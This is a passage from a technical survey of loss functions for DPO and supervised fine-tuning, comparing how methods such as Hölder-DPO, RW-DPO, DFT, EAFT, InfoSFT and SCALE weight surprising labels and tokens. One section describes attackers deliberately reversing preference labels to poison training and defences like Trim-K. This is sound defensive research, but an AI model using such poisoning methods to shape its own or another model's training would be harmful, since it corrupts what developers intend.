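The weight is then 1 − *p* + *ε* / (1 − 2*ε*). Noisier labels get more weight because wrong labels cancel part of the push from correct ones, and the increase restores the average push to what clean labels would have produced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of *ε* between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation. At 0.5 the labels are pure noise and the formula divides by zero.

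Both methods change every weight by the same amount, so neither of them treats a shocking label with special suspicion.

Distributionally robust methods avoid assuming a known error rate. They allow for the possibility that the true distribution of comparisons differs somewhat from the training data. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to the labels alone. If a share *q* of annotators prefers response A, their method trains on the least favourable share within

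*q* ± √(*ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*))

where *ρ* sets the amount of caution. With *q* at 0.7 and *ρ* at 0.1, a model that favours A trains towards 0.555 instead of 0.7. If the annotators are unanimous, or there is only one of them, the adjustment is zero and the method becomes ordinary DPO. The caution comes from disagreement among people, and a lone label that shocks the model still has its full DPO weight.

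### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wanted a loss that would ignore extremely surprising labels. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the DPO weight by the model's probability of the label, raised to a power *γ*:

Hölder-DPO weight = *p*^*γ* × (1 − *p*)

The table compares the weights for four reward margins, with *ε* at 0.1 and *γ* at 1.

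| Reward margin | Probability of the label | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.0025 |

The first three methods give a label more weight the more it surprises the model. The Hölder-DPO weight is largest when the model gives the label a probability of one half, and it falls as surprise grows beyond that. At a margin of −6, it takes about 400 labels under Hölder-DPO to push the model as hard as one label does under DPO. The ideal Bayesian learner becomes more open to a second surprising label after seeing the first, but the Hölder-DPO weight depends only on the model's current prediction, however many annotators have already disagreed with it.

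Fujisawa and colleagues describe this property exactly with the influence function, a standard tool in robust statistics. It measures how fast the model's fitted parameters change as the share of reversed labels in a clean data set rises from zero. For these losses, the influence is proportional to the average push from the reversed labels, so it rises and falls with the weights in the table. A loss is redescending if the influence falls to zero as the probability the model assigns to the reversed labels approaches zero.

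They prove that Hölder-DPO is redescending, and present a theorem that DPO and four of its variants are not. The influence levels off at a constant for DPO, at a lower constant for conservative DPO, and at a higher one for robust DPO. It is unbounded for IPO, a variant based on squared error. For the fourth variant, a distributionally robust method from 2024 called Dr. DPO, the theorem is hard to reconcile with the loss they print, which amounts to −(1/*k*) × log(average of *p*^*k*), where *k* is a positive setting. The slope of this loss gives each label a weight proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*), which does fall to zero for very improbable labels.

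The influence function describes only the effect of adding a few errors to a clean data set. To handle data with 20% or more wrong labels, Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that a model with the right preferences would give the wrong labels a probability close to zero, which they call tail contamination. If so, the wrong labels barely affect a redescending loss, and a developer can identify them after training. The developer estimates the share of wrong labels from the model's probabilities, then removes that share of the data, starting with the least probable labels.

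### Finding and removing wrong labels

Fujisawa and colleagues tested this by deliberately reversing labels. In one experiment, they used 10,000 comparisons to train a small language model, GPT2-large, to write positive film reviews. With 40% of the labels reversed and *γ* at its default of 2, the method estimated that 24% were wrong, and 93% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. Raising *γ* to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but reduced the share of flagged labels that were wrong to 83%. In a second experiment, on conversations with an assistant, the method detected reversed labels almost perfectly.

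They then ran the method on Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data, without reversing any labels, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. This is in line with the earlier findings on noise in popular collections. Removing the suspect comparisons improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

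However, not all of the removed comparisons were slips. When the researchers read examples, they found many prompts that a model should refuse but where both responses gave the information. An annotator who has to choose between two bad answers cannot report that both are bad, so the label may be inconsistent even if the annotator was careful. As with the junior colleague's embarrassment, the feedback cannot record what the person cares about.

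Detection looks much harder in newer work. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability *w* between 0 and 1:

P(label) = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)

If the reliability *w* is 1, training uses the label as given; at ½ it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses it. RW-DPO estimates *w* along with the model, and leaves *w* at exactly 1 if the model's prediction matches the label or only mildly contradicts it.

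In simulations where the only wrong labels were on clear-cut comparisons, RW-DPO found 95% of them, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was trained on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30% of labels reversed at random, RW-DPO found only 30–31% of the reversed labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong. The two Fujisawa experiments used easier data. The film-review data left out near-ties, and GPT-4 had written the preferred responses in the conversation data, which probably made them easy to tell from the rejected ones.

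Luo and colleagues also compared RW-DPO with *PLC-DPO* (2026), which treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie and blends the corresponding losses. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred each model's responses to those of a model trained by DPO on the unaltered labels.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
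| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods perform no worse as the errors increase, but good results do not show that a method has found the errors. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, yet Luo and colleagues found that it spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. It is unclear why PLC-DPO works, since conservative DPO also spreads its correction evenly and did worst.

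### Deliberately reversed labels

An attacker would choose which labels to reverse, and one who studies the data can pick the comparisons that matter most. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed how much damage one dishonest labeller can do to an undefended method.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against this without looking for surprising labels. They study simple models in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features. Reversing a label in such a model always changes its push by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far:

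impact = *β* × distance between the features of the two responses

A developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each reversal could do. One defence, Trim-K, deletes the *K* comparisons with the highest impact, where *K* is the largest number of labels the attacker could have reversed. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

They tested soft trimming and Trim-K on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, with 30% of the labels reversed. When the attack targeted the highest-impact comparisons, the trained model's divergence from one trained on clean data was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for soft trimming and 0.018 for Trim-K. Trimming helped less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. Adding it to a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the divergence by 9.3%. With smaller attacks, discarding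 good data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantees no longer hold if the attacker reverses more than *K* labels.

The impact score is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so trimming is no more likely to remove a comparison whose label contradicts the model than one whose label agrees with it. Trimming may still remove useful comparisons. Hölder-DPO and RW-DPO do single out labels that contradict the model, so they depend much more on whether contradicting the model is a sign of error.

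### Is a very unlikely label a mistake?

Bayes' rule gives a partial answer. Suppose 10% of labels are random reversals, and the model's probabilities match how often people really hold each preference. A label with a margin of −6 then has a 98% chance of being a reversal. At a margin of −2, the chance is 45%, so the annotator probably meant the label.

One label is often not enough to tell whether it was reversed, even for a method that knows the true margins. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test still errs with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|margin|)). That is 12% for a margin of 2 and 0.25% for a margin of 6. Identifying every reversal in a data set requires margins that grow with the natural logarithm of its size, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. Collecting more pairs with one label each therefore makes perfect recovery harder,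 but a second label on the same pair would help.

These calculations assume that the model, or at least the tester, knows the true preferences. If the model is wrong, a genuine correction looks the same as a reversal. RW-DPO therefore starts from a model trained by ordinary DPO. Its equations would fit the data equally well with every label reversed and every reliability swapped, so the starting model has to determine which direction is treated as correct. Luo and colleagues' guarantees hold only if that model points in roughly the right direction, and they note that errors tied to some feature of the responses can prevent this.

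Annotator bias is common. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who favour long or harmful responses. If enough annotators reward length, the model learns to predict that longer answers will be preferred, and the surprising labels come from careful annotators who chose a short answer. Discounting surprising labels would then preserve the bias. The paper's method instead uses a small set of biased examples to teach the model the bias, then trains it away from that pattern. With 15% of labels reversed to favour harm, this method scored 2.94 on a harmfulness scale, compared with 3.67 for DPO and 3.96 for robust DPO. However, a developer needs to suspect a particular bias before collecting such examples.

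The tail contamination assumption also fails if people mostly make mistakes on close calls. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that weights individual words and word fragments, tests two kinds of noise. In the first, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In the second, the chance of error is 1 − σ(*α* × true margin), so it shrinks as the better response becomes more obvious. With *α* at 0.5, the chance is 38% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 6. Under this second kind of noise, most errors would fall where the model is unsure, and Hölder-DPO gives those labels the most weight.

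*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, training models to learn less from close comparisons and more from clear ones. The method improved average benchmark scores by 4.4%. But an automated reward model made each pair by choosing the best and worst of five responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who disagree.

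### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two collections where several people had judged each pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. The most common cause was how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements. Others included formatting, taste in creative writing, unclear prompts, and whether the model should have refused.

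Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the two collections. Multiplying these figures by the rates of disagreement gives roughly 5–6% of all pairs in each collection. This is far below the 25% that Hölder-DPO flagged in Anthropic's data, although the data sets differ and annotators can also make mistakes without disagreeing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. Categorizing the disagreements took some judgement, however, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately.

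*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between two kinds of disagreement among annotators. If they disagree because they were inattentive or the guidelines were unclear, a developer can fix the mistakes and the guidelines. If they disagree because the task calls on their own beliefs and experience, the disagreement is information that the developer should keep.

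Ordinary training already loses much of this information. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. One large public reward model assigned its preferred response an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs that most of them had called ties. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem. A minority's labels will be very surprising under such a model, so a redescending loss will discount them.

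The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues use in practice can make this worse, because it contains a further term that multiplies the weight by 1 − *p* again. At their default power of 2, the weight is then proportional to *p*² × (1 − *p*)². Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer B, and the model currently gives A a probability of 0.8. A label for A has a weight proportional to 0.8² × 0.2², and a label for B has a weight proportional to 0.2² × 0.8². These weights are equal, and would be at any other probability, so the majority always wins and the model moves towards certainty that A is better. DPO would settle at a probability of 0.7, as would this loss at a power of 1.

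Settling at 70% may not satisfy anyone either. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) trains one model on the combined labels of two simulated annotators with different tastes, and the result matches neither annotator. Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of opinions about each response instead of a single score. It was better at telling pairs that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, raising a standard accuracy measure (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.16.

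### Preferences that have changed

A surprising label may also be newer than the rest. Companies collect comparisons over months or years, and Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that ordinary DPO treats a change in people's preferences as label noise. Their method multiplies each label's weight by a discount for age:

weight = *d*^age × (1 − *p*)

A label's age is the number of time steps between it and the newest labels, and *d* lies between 0 and 1. At the paper's usual setting of *d* = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05 discounts old observations at the same rate. A new label keeps its full DPO weight however surprising it is, so the model can still learn quickly from a change.

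Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences by labelling older comparisons with one reward model and newer ones with another. When the switch came late and affected most of the labels, their method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than the standard methods. It did no worse than DPO when preferences had not changed. In another test, answers to survey questions drifted gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Their method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

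Using the discount requires the date of each comparison and a well-chosen *d*. In theory, forgetting should be faster when preferences change more, as it is in the Kalman filter, but a developer rarely knows in advance how much they will change. Forgetting also discards evidence. The theoretical bound on the method's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas methods for unchanging preferences can achieve the square root.

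Removing the most surprising labels from a data set could undo the benefit of collecting new ones. Suppose preferences on every pair reverse at step 81 of 100. Old labels then outnumber new ones by four to one, so a model trained on all of them predicts the old answers. The new labels look like errors, and a developer who deletes the least probable fifth of the data would remove the current preferences. The developer could catch the mistake by checking the labels' dates, because careless errors should occur throughout the data set, while these deletions would all come from the last 20 steps.

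## Surprising demonstrations in language-model fine-tuning

A user can also correct an assistant by writing out the reply it should have given. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train language models on large collections of such demonstrations, usually before any preference training. A demonstration specifies every word of the reply, but the model would have written most of those words anyway. Most of the surprise comes from the few remaining words, and the loss function determines how much the model learns from them.

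### The standard loss, token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. During fine-tuning, the model receives the prompt and the demonstrated reply up to some point, and it gives the next demonstrated token a probability *p*. The standard loss is the sum of the logarithmic surprises:

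loss = sum of −log *p* over all tokens in the demonstration

To reduce this loss, training raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. As in DPO, 1 − *p* is the prediction error.

Suppose the meeting assistant would have written "I've moved your Friday meeting to Monday morning," and the user's demonstration is "Shall I move your Friday meeting to Monday morning?" The model gives "I've" a probability of 0.97 as the first word and "Shall" a probability of 0.02, so "Shall" gets a push of 0.98. The rest of the sentence is easy to predict after "Shall". If the model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.95, that token gets a push of 0.05. Almost all of the correction goes to the word that makes the reply a question, which is the change the user wanted.

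The same rule can also make its largest corrections on words that don't matter. If the user had opened with "Want me to", the first word might have been just as improbable, but the message would have been the same. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, observe that a single demonstration can mix essential reasoning with interchangeable wording, formatting habits and occasional errors. The standard loss makes the largest correction wherever *p* is lowest, whichever of these is the cause.

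### Dynamic fine-tuning

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this emphasis on improbable tokens explains why fine-tuned models often do badly on new problems. They rewrite the standard loss as if the model were producing its own replies and earning a reward only when a reply matched the demonstration. The reward for a match is then 1/*p*, which is 50 for "Shall" and 1,000 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand. They conclude that improbable tokens produce excessively large and unstable updates.

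The 1/*p* argument is weaker than it looks. A model that gives "Shall" a probability of 0.02 would produce it only one time in 50, so a reward of 50 has an average effect of 1. Li, He and colleagues make this point, and note that the push on a token's score is always bounded. A better reason to worry about improbable tokens is that some are not worth learning.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by *p*. Training treats this multiplier as a fixed number, so the push becomes *p* × (1 − *p*). "Shall" now gets 0.02 instead of 0.98, while a token with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25. An older method, focal loss, does the reverse by giving extra weight to examples that a model predicts poorly. Wu and colleagues justify the change by saying that models used to learn too little from their training data, whereas large language models tend to memorise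 it.

The experiments covered five models, each trained on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, the average score on five tests rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with the standard loss and to 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). On one set of olympiad problems, its score fell from 15.9 to 12.6 with the standard loss and rose to 27.1 with DFT.

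### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place both losses in one family:

loss for a token = (1 − *p*^*α*) / *α*

push on its score = *p*^*α* × (1 − *p*)

As *α* approaches 0, this becomes the standard loss. At *α* = 1 it is equivalent to DFT, and larger values damp improbable tokens more. The push is largest at *p* = *α* / (1 + *α*), which is 0 for the standard loss, 0.5 for DFT and 0.91 when *α* is 10. The loss is redescending whenever *α* is above 0, and its curve has the same shape as Hölder-DPO's.

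The researchers compared the losses on tasks that differed in how much the models already knew. They measured this by the average probability each model gave to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. Mathematics was familiar because the models had seen a great deal of it in their original training, medicine was partly familiar, and a puzzle in which letters are drawn with keyboard characters was unfamiliar. The table shows the range of average probabilities across four models and one model's scores on each task.

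| Task | Average token probability | Model scored | Before training | Standard loss | DFT (*α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76–0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | 0.50–0.59 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | 0.01–0.07 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Damping did much better than the standard loss in mathematics and made little difference in medicine. On the puzzles, the model trained with DFT never gave an exactly correct answer. Its score for how closely its answers resembled the right ones fell from 44.9 before training to 10.2 after, while training with the standard loss raised that score to 82.5.

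The same pattern appeared in programming and in languages that the models barely knew. With a model that had already trained heavily on code, DFT averaged 77.8 at programming, compared with 74.7 for the standard loss. The standard loss did better in seven unfamiliar languages, including Wolof and Zulu, where one model averaged 16.1 with it and 11.5 with DFT.

The shape of the curve explains the failure on puzzles. At *p* = 0.01, DFT's push is a hundredth of the standard one, so a model that starts with a probability near zero for every demonstrated token barely learns at first. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens, the demonstration always shows the less probable one, and training acts directly on the scores in small steps. Raising that token's probability from 1% to 50% then takes about 19 times as much training with DFT as with the standard loss. If the token starts at 0.01%,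 it takes nearly a thousand times as much. The model would eventually learn the correction with DFT, but more surprising corrections need more repetition.

Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested whether improbable tokens were the problem in mathematics. When they kept the standard loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2, slightly better than with DFT. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best results came from training only on the 10% of tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability. A model can learn few new facts or methods from tokens it was already likely to produce, so much of the gain probably came from making it more consistent in using what it had already learned.

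The way they tested the models supports this interpretation. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but a developer can make it always take the most probable one. The mathematics tests used random picks, while the medicine and puzzle tests used the most probable token. Random picks lower the score of a model whose most probable tokens give the right answer but which spreads its probability widely. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on a similar sample of the mathematics data and had it take the most probable token. It scored 61.6 on a standard test with the standard loss and 59.2 with DFT. With random picks, Li, Qiu and colleagues had found 42.5 with the standard loss and 65.3 with DFT on what appears to be the same test. When the 7-billion-parameter model took the most probable token,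 DFT still scored higher on this test (65.4 against 53.4), but it scored lower on a set of competition problems (34.1 against 39.9). The large gap in the table therefore overstates how much more mathematics the damped models learned.

A further experiment varied the quality of the feedback instead of the task. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about everyday science. With clean answers, it reached 95.0% accuracy with the standard loss and 93.4% with DFT. After they added what they describe as small amounts of label noise, accuracy with the standard loss fell to 27.0%, close to guessing among four options, while DFT still reached 91.6%. A few random errors should not cause such a large drop, because the correct answer would still be the most common one in the data, so the size of the effect may depend on how they added the noise. Still,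 the experiment suggests that the choice of loss depends on how many of the surprising answers are mistakes, as with jumps and outliers in ratings, and not only on the model's prior knowledge.

### Forgetting

The delta rule stores each estimate as a separate number, so a wrong lesson about meetings doesn't change the assistant's estimates about lunch. A language model stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Changing those weights to make "Shall" more probable may also make the model worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

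Learning from surprising feedback can make a language model forget other things, so a developer has a reason to damp such feedback even when it is right. A demonstration that contradicts the model can require a large change to its weights, and the developer has to decide whether the lesson justifies the possible loss of other knowledge. The Kalman filter has no term for this loss, because it weights a rating only by how informative it is.

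*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a low *p*. The model may lack valid knowledge that it could learn, or the demonstration may conflict with something it already knows well. The standard loss produces equally strong updates in both cases. In the paper's measurements, a model had forgotten a larger share of tokens after 100 training steps than after 10.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, try to separate the two cases by looking at the rest of the model's prediction. They use entropy, the average surprise that the model expects from its own next token:

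entropy = −sum of P(token) × log P(token) over the possible tokens

Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and high when it spreads its probability over many. A demonstrated token is called a "confident conflict" when the model gives it low probability and the entropy of the model's prediction is also low. For example, the model might put almost all its probability on "ball" when describing an object, where the demonstration has "truncated icosahedron".

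Their method, EAFT, multiplies the standard loss for each token by a number between 0 and 1. This multiplier is the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens divided by its maximum possible value, log 20, or about 3. In the meeting example, the model gave "I've" a probability of 0.97 and "Shall" 0.02. If the remaining 0.01 belongs to a single third token, the multiplier is about 0.05, and the push on "Shall" falls from 0.98 to 0.05. If another model also gave "Shall" 0.02 but spread the rest evenly over 19 other openings, the multiplier would be almost 1 and the push would stay near 0.98. DFT would give "Shall" a push of 0.02 in both cases.

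Diao and colleagues trained several models on a new task, then tested them on that task and on general abilities: broad knowledge, following instructions, and working out what Chinese pronouns refer to.

| Model and new task | Task: before | Task: standard | Task: EAFT | General: before | General: standard | General: EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
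| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using software tools | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

EAFT learned the new task about as well as the standard loss in every row and forgot less, though the size of this benefit varied widely. It avoided about four-fifths of the decline in general ability for the first model, but only about a third for GLM4-9B. DFT did poorly in these tests. It lowered the first model's mathematics score to 63.5, below its starting score, and its general score to 78.1.

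### What confident conflicts contain

An early experiment by Diao and colleagues suggested that most of the forgetting comes from confident conflicts, where the model strongly expects a different token from the one in the training data. When fine-tuning ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, the model lost almost none of its general abilities.

Ignoring such tokens altogether can hurt performance, however. In a later test, the researchers dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and the first model scored 65.6 in mathematics, compared with 69.3 for EAFT and 68.3 before any training. They conclude that confident conflicts carry signals the model needs, so a method should weaken their influence rather than delete them. The test supports this only indirectly, because the dropped tokens also included many that the model had predicted correctly.

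The conflicts were mostly names, such as "Jayden", along with rare technical terms and noise. This may be why damping them does so little harm in mathematics, where a model does not need to learn that the person in a word problem is called Jayden. An assistant that works for Jayden does need to learn the name.

The method also treats high entropy as a sign that the model has something to learn, which is debatable. Under the Kalman filter, a learner should learn faster when its estimate of the user's opinion is uncertain and more slowly when the user's ratings vary widely. Entropy can be high for either reason. A model may spread its probability over 20 openings because it has learned too little about what this user wants, or because all 20 would be fine. EAFT gives the demonstrated opening a high weight in both cases, although the model has little to learn in the second.

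Other researchers also use entropy but draw the opposite conclusion. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) leaves out tokens that have both high entropy and high KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) uses entropy to tell ambiguity from error, then gives less weight to tokens that others could replace and more to tokens where the model was plainly wrong. This method would give a confident mistake extra weight, while EAFT would give it hardly any. The right weight depends on whether the model's confidence is justified, which entropy does not measure.

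Diao and colleagues say much the same about their own method. They designed EAFT to add abilities to a model without erasing its existing knowledge, and they advise against using it to correct outdated facts, because it would treat each correction as a conflict and suppress it. They also warn that if a model is confidently wrong, EAFT will preserve the error. In an appendix, they list as an advantage that EAFT adjusts during training, giving a token less weight if the model becomes overconfident about something false. But if the demonstration contradicts the falsehood, giving its tokens less weight makes the falsehood harder to correct.

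Both warnings apply to the meeting assistant. Suppose a user has been happy for months to have meetings moved, but now wants the assistant to ask first. The assistant's habit is based on an outdated fact about the user, and the assistant is confident in it because it worked for so long. A newly installed assistant with no firm habit would learn at nearly full strength from the same demonstration of asking first.

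### InfoSFT

Sabbaghi and colleagues begin by asking which tokens training should prioritize if it may move the model's predictions only a limited distance from where they started.

Their answer depends on a number that nobody knows, the probability *e* with which the expert who wrote the demonstration would have used that token. They prove that the best update raises the model's probability to *e* and stops there. If an expert would begin with "Shall" 30% of the time, one demonstration that begins with "Shall" should not push the model towards 100%. The ideal multiplier on the standard push is

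*p* × (logit(*e*) − logit(*p*))

where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). It is positive when the expert uses the token more than the model would, and negative when the model already overuses it.

Since *e* is unknown, InfoSFT replaces it with 0.93, roughly the average probability that models give to the tokens in their own correct answers. That average ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 across the models and tasks measured. When the formula gives a negative number, InfoSFT uses zero, because otherwise training would make common words like "of" less probable and spoil the model's prose. The table compares the multipliers, each of which is multiplied by 1 − *p* to give the full push on a token's score.

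| Method | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| EAFT | 0.02 to 1 | 0.23 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| InfoSFT | 0.07 | 1.29 | 0.35 |

EAFT has a range in each column because its multiplier depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. The range is widest for improbable tokens, where it matters most whether the model is confident or uncertain. InfoSFT gives its highest multiplier to tokens of middling probability. It still reduces the weight of very surprising tokens, but at *p* = 0.01 it gives them seven times as much weight as DFT does.

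When models took the most probable token, InfoSFT scored 69.7 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ahead of DFT at 65.4 and the standard loss at 53.4. It also led on the competition problems. To measure forgetting, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained another model on chemistry questions and on using software tools, with eight or ten combinations of training settings for each method. Across these combinations, InfoSFT gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With the standard loss, the model learned tool use more thoroughly but forgot more.

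InfoSFT performed worse than the standard loss when the demonstrations used an unfamiliar format. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model on solutions that set out a long chain of reasoning between special markers before giving the answer. The model initially assigned the markers very low probability, so every form of damping slowed its learning. On a set of competition problems, the model scored 43.7 before training, 52.4 after two passes through the data with the standard loss, 47.5 with InfoSFT and 38.1 with DFT.

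On harder problems, a model trained for one pass with the standard loss and then one with InfoSFT solved 50.0% in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 43.3% after two standard passes. The standard pass made the new format familiar, and InfoSFT could then refine the model's responses within that format. A value learner could do the same with a new user, learning freely from early demonstrations and giving surprising ones less weight only after it has a reasonable picture of what the user wants.

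### SCALE

Damping during training forces a developer to decide how much to learn from a surprise before seeing what the lesson does to the model. Li, He and colleagues postpone the decision. Their method, SCALE, first fine-tunes a model with the standard loss, then freezes both the original model and the learned change. It adds small adjustable gates that multiply the learned change at each token and in each part of the network:

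output = original output + *λ* × learned change

A *λ* of 1 leaves the change as it is, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. Multiplying the training loss by zero or a positive number cannot directly reverse a lesson in this way.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6 on five mathematics tests with SCALE, compared with 37.5 for DFT, 22.7 for EAFT and 21.9 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same type. The 43.6 overstates SCALE's performance, because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for *λ* and reported the one that scored best on those same tests. But with a single fixed range and three repetitions, SCALE still scored 37.8 to DFT's 32.3 on the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model.

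SCALE sets the gates to make the model's predictions as confident as possible, without checking whether they are correct. In a simple case with two answers, Li, He and colleagues show that this strengthens helpful changes if the model already favours the right answer and harmful changes if it favours the wrong one. The decision comes later than in EAFT, but it still depends on the model being mostly right.

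### Demonstrations without an answer key

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where anyone can check whether a model that ignored surprising tokens still gets the right result. For their mathematics data, Diao and colleagues had a large model write the solutions and kept only those with correct answers. A token that surprised the model in training was therefore often part of a different but valid solution. When a user demonstrates what they want, there may be no other way to get the same result, and the surprising word may be the only part of the demonstration that shows it.

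In the experiment closest to everyday requests, Li, Qiu and colleagues trained three sizes of the same model on about 140,000 general instructions and responses, using either DFT or the standard loss. An automated judge then compared the trained models' responses. After a correction for length, it preferred the DFT model's response 41.0% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. The researchers interpret this as a sign that damping helps more as a model's prior knowledge improves. The batch sizes and learning rates also differed between the three models, so size may not be the only cause. The judge assessed the general quality of the responses, and a model can write better replies without having learned anything surprising about a particular user.

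General ability could even make the problem worse. A large model may accurately predict what most people want and still be wrong about one person. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers choose a loss by checking the average probability of the demonstrated tokens. Suppose the demonstration is "Shall I move your Friday meeting to Monday morning?", where "Shall" has a probability of 0.02 and the other nine tokens, counting the question mark, average 0.9. The overall average is 0.81, the same as for mathematics, so developers who used this check would choose damping. But the model could already predict the other nine tokens, and damping would suppress learning from "Shall", the only token that carries the correction.

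The methods also differ in how they treat disagreement, which doesn't arise in a problem with one correct answer. Suppose 70% of users demonstrate asking first, 30% demonstrate moving the meeting straight away, and the model cannot tell the users apart. With the standard loss, the opposing pushes balance when the model asks 70% of the time. They balance at the same point under EAFT, because entropy is the same whichever opening a user demonstrates, and at about 74% under InfoSFT. Under DFT, as under Fujisawa and colleagues' practical loss for comparisons, the two kinds of demonstration always push equally hard in opposite directions, so the model moves towards always asking, the more common demonstration. In mathematics, this kind of certainty improved DFT's scores when models picked tokens at random. Here it would make the model disregard what 30% of users want, however many demonstrations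 they supplied.

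## Robots that learn less from corrections they cannot explain

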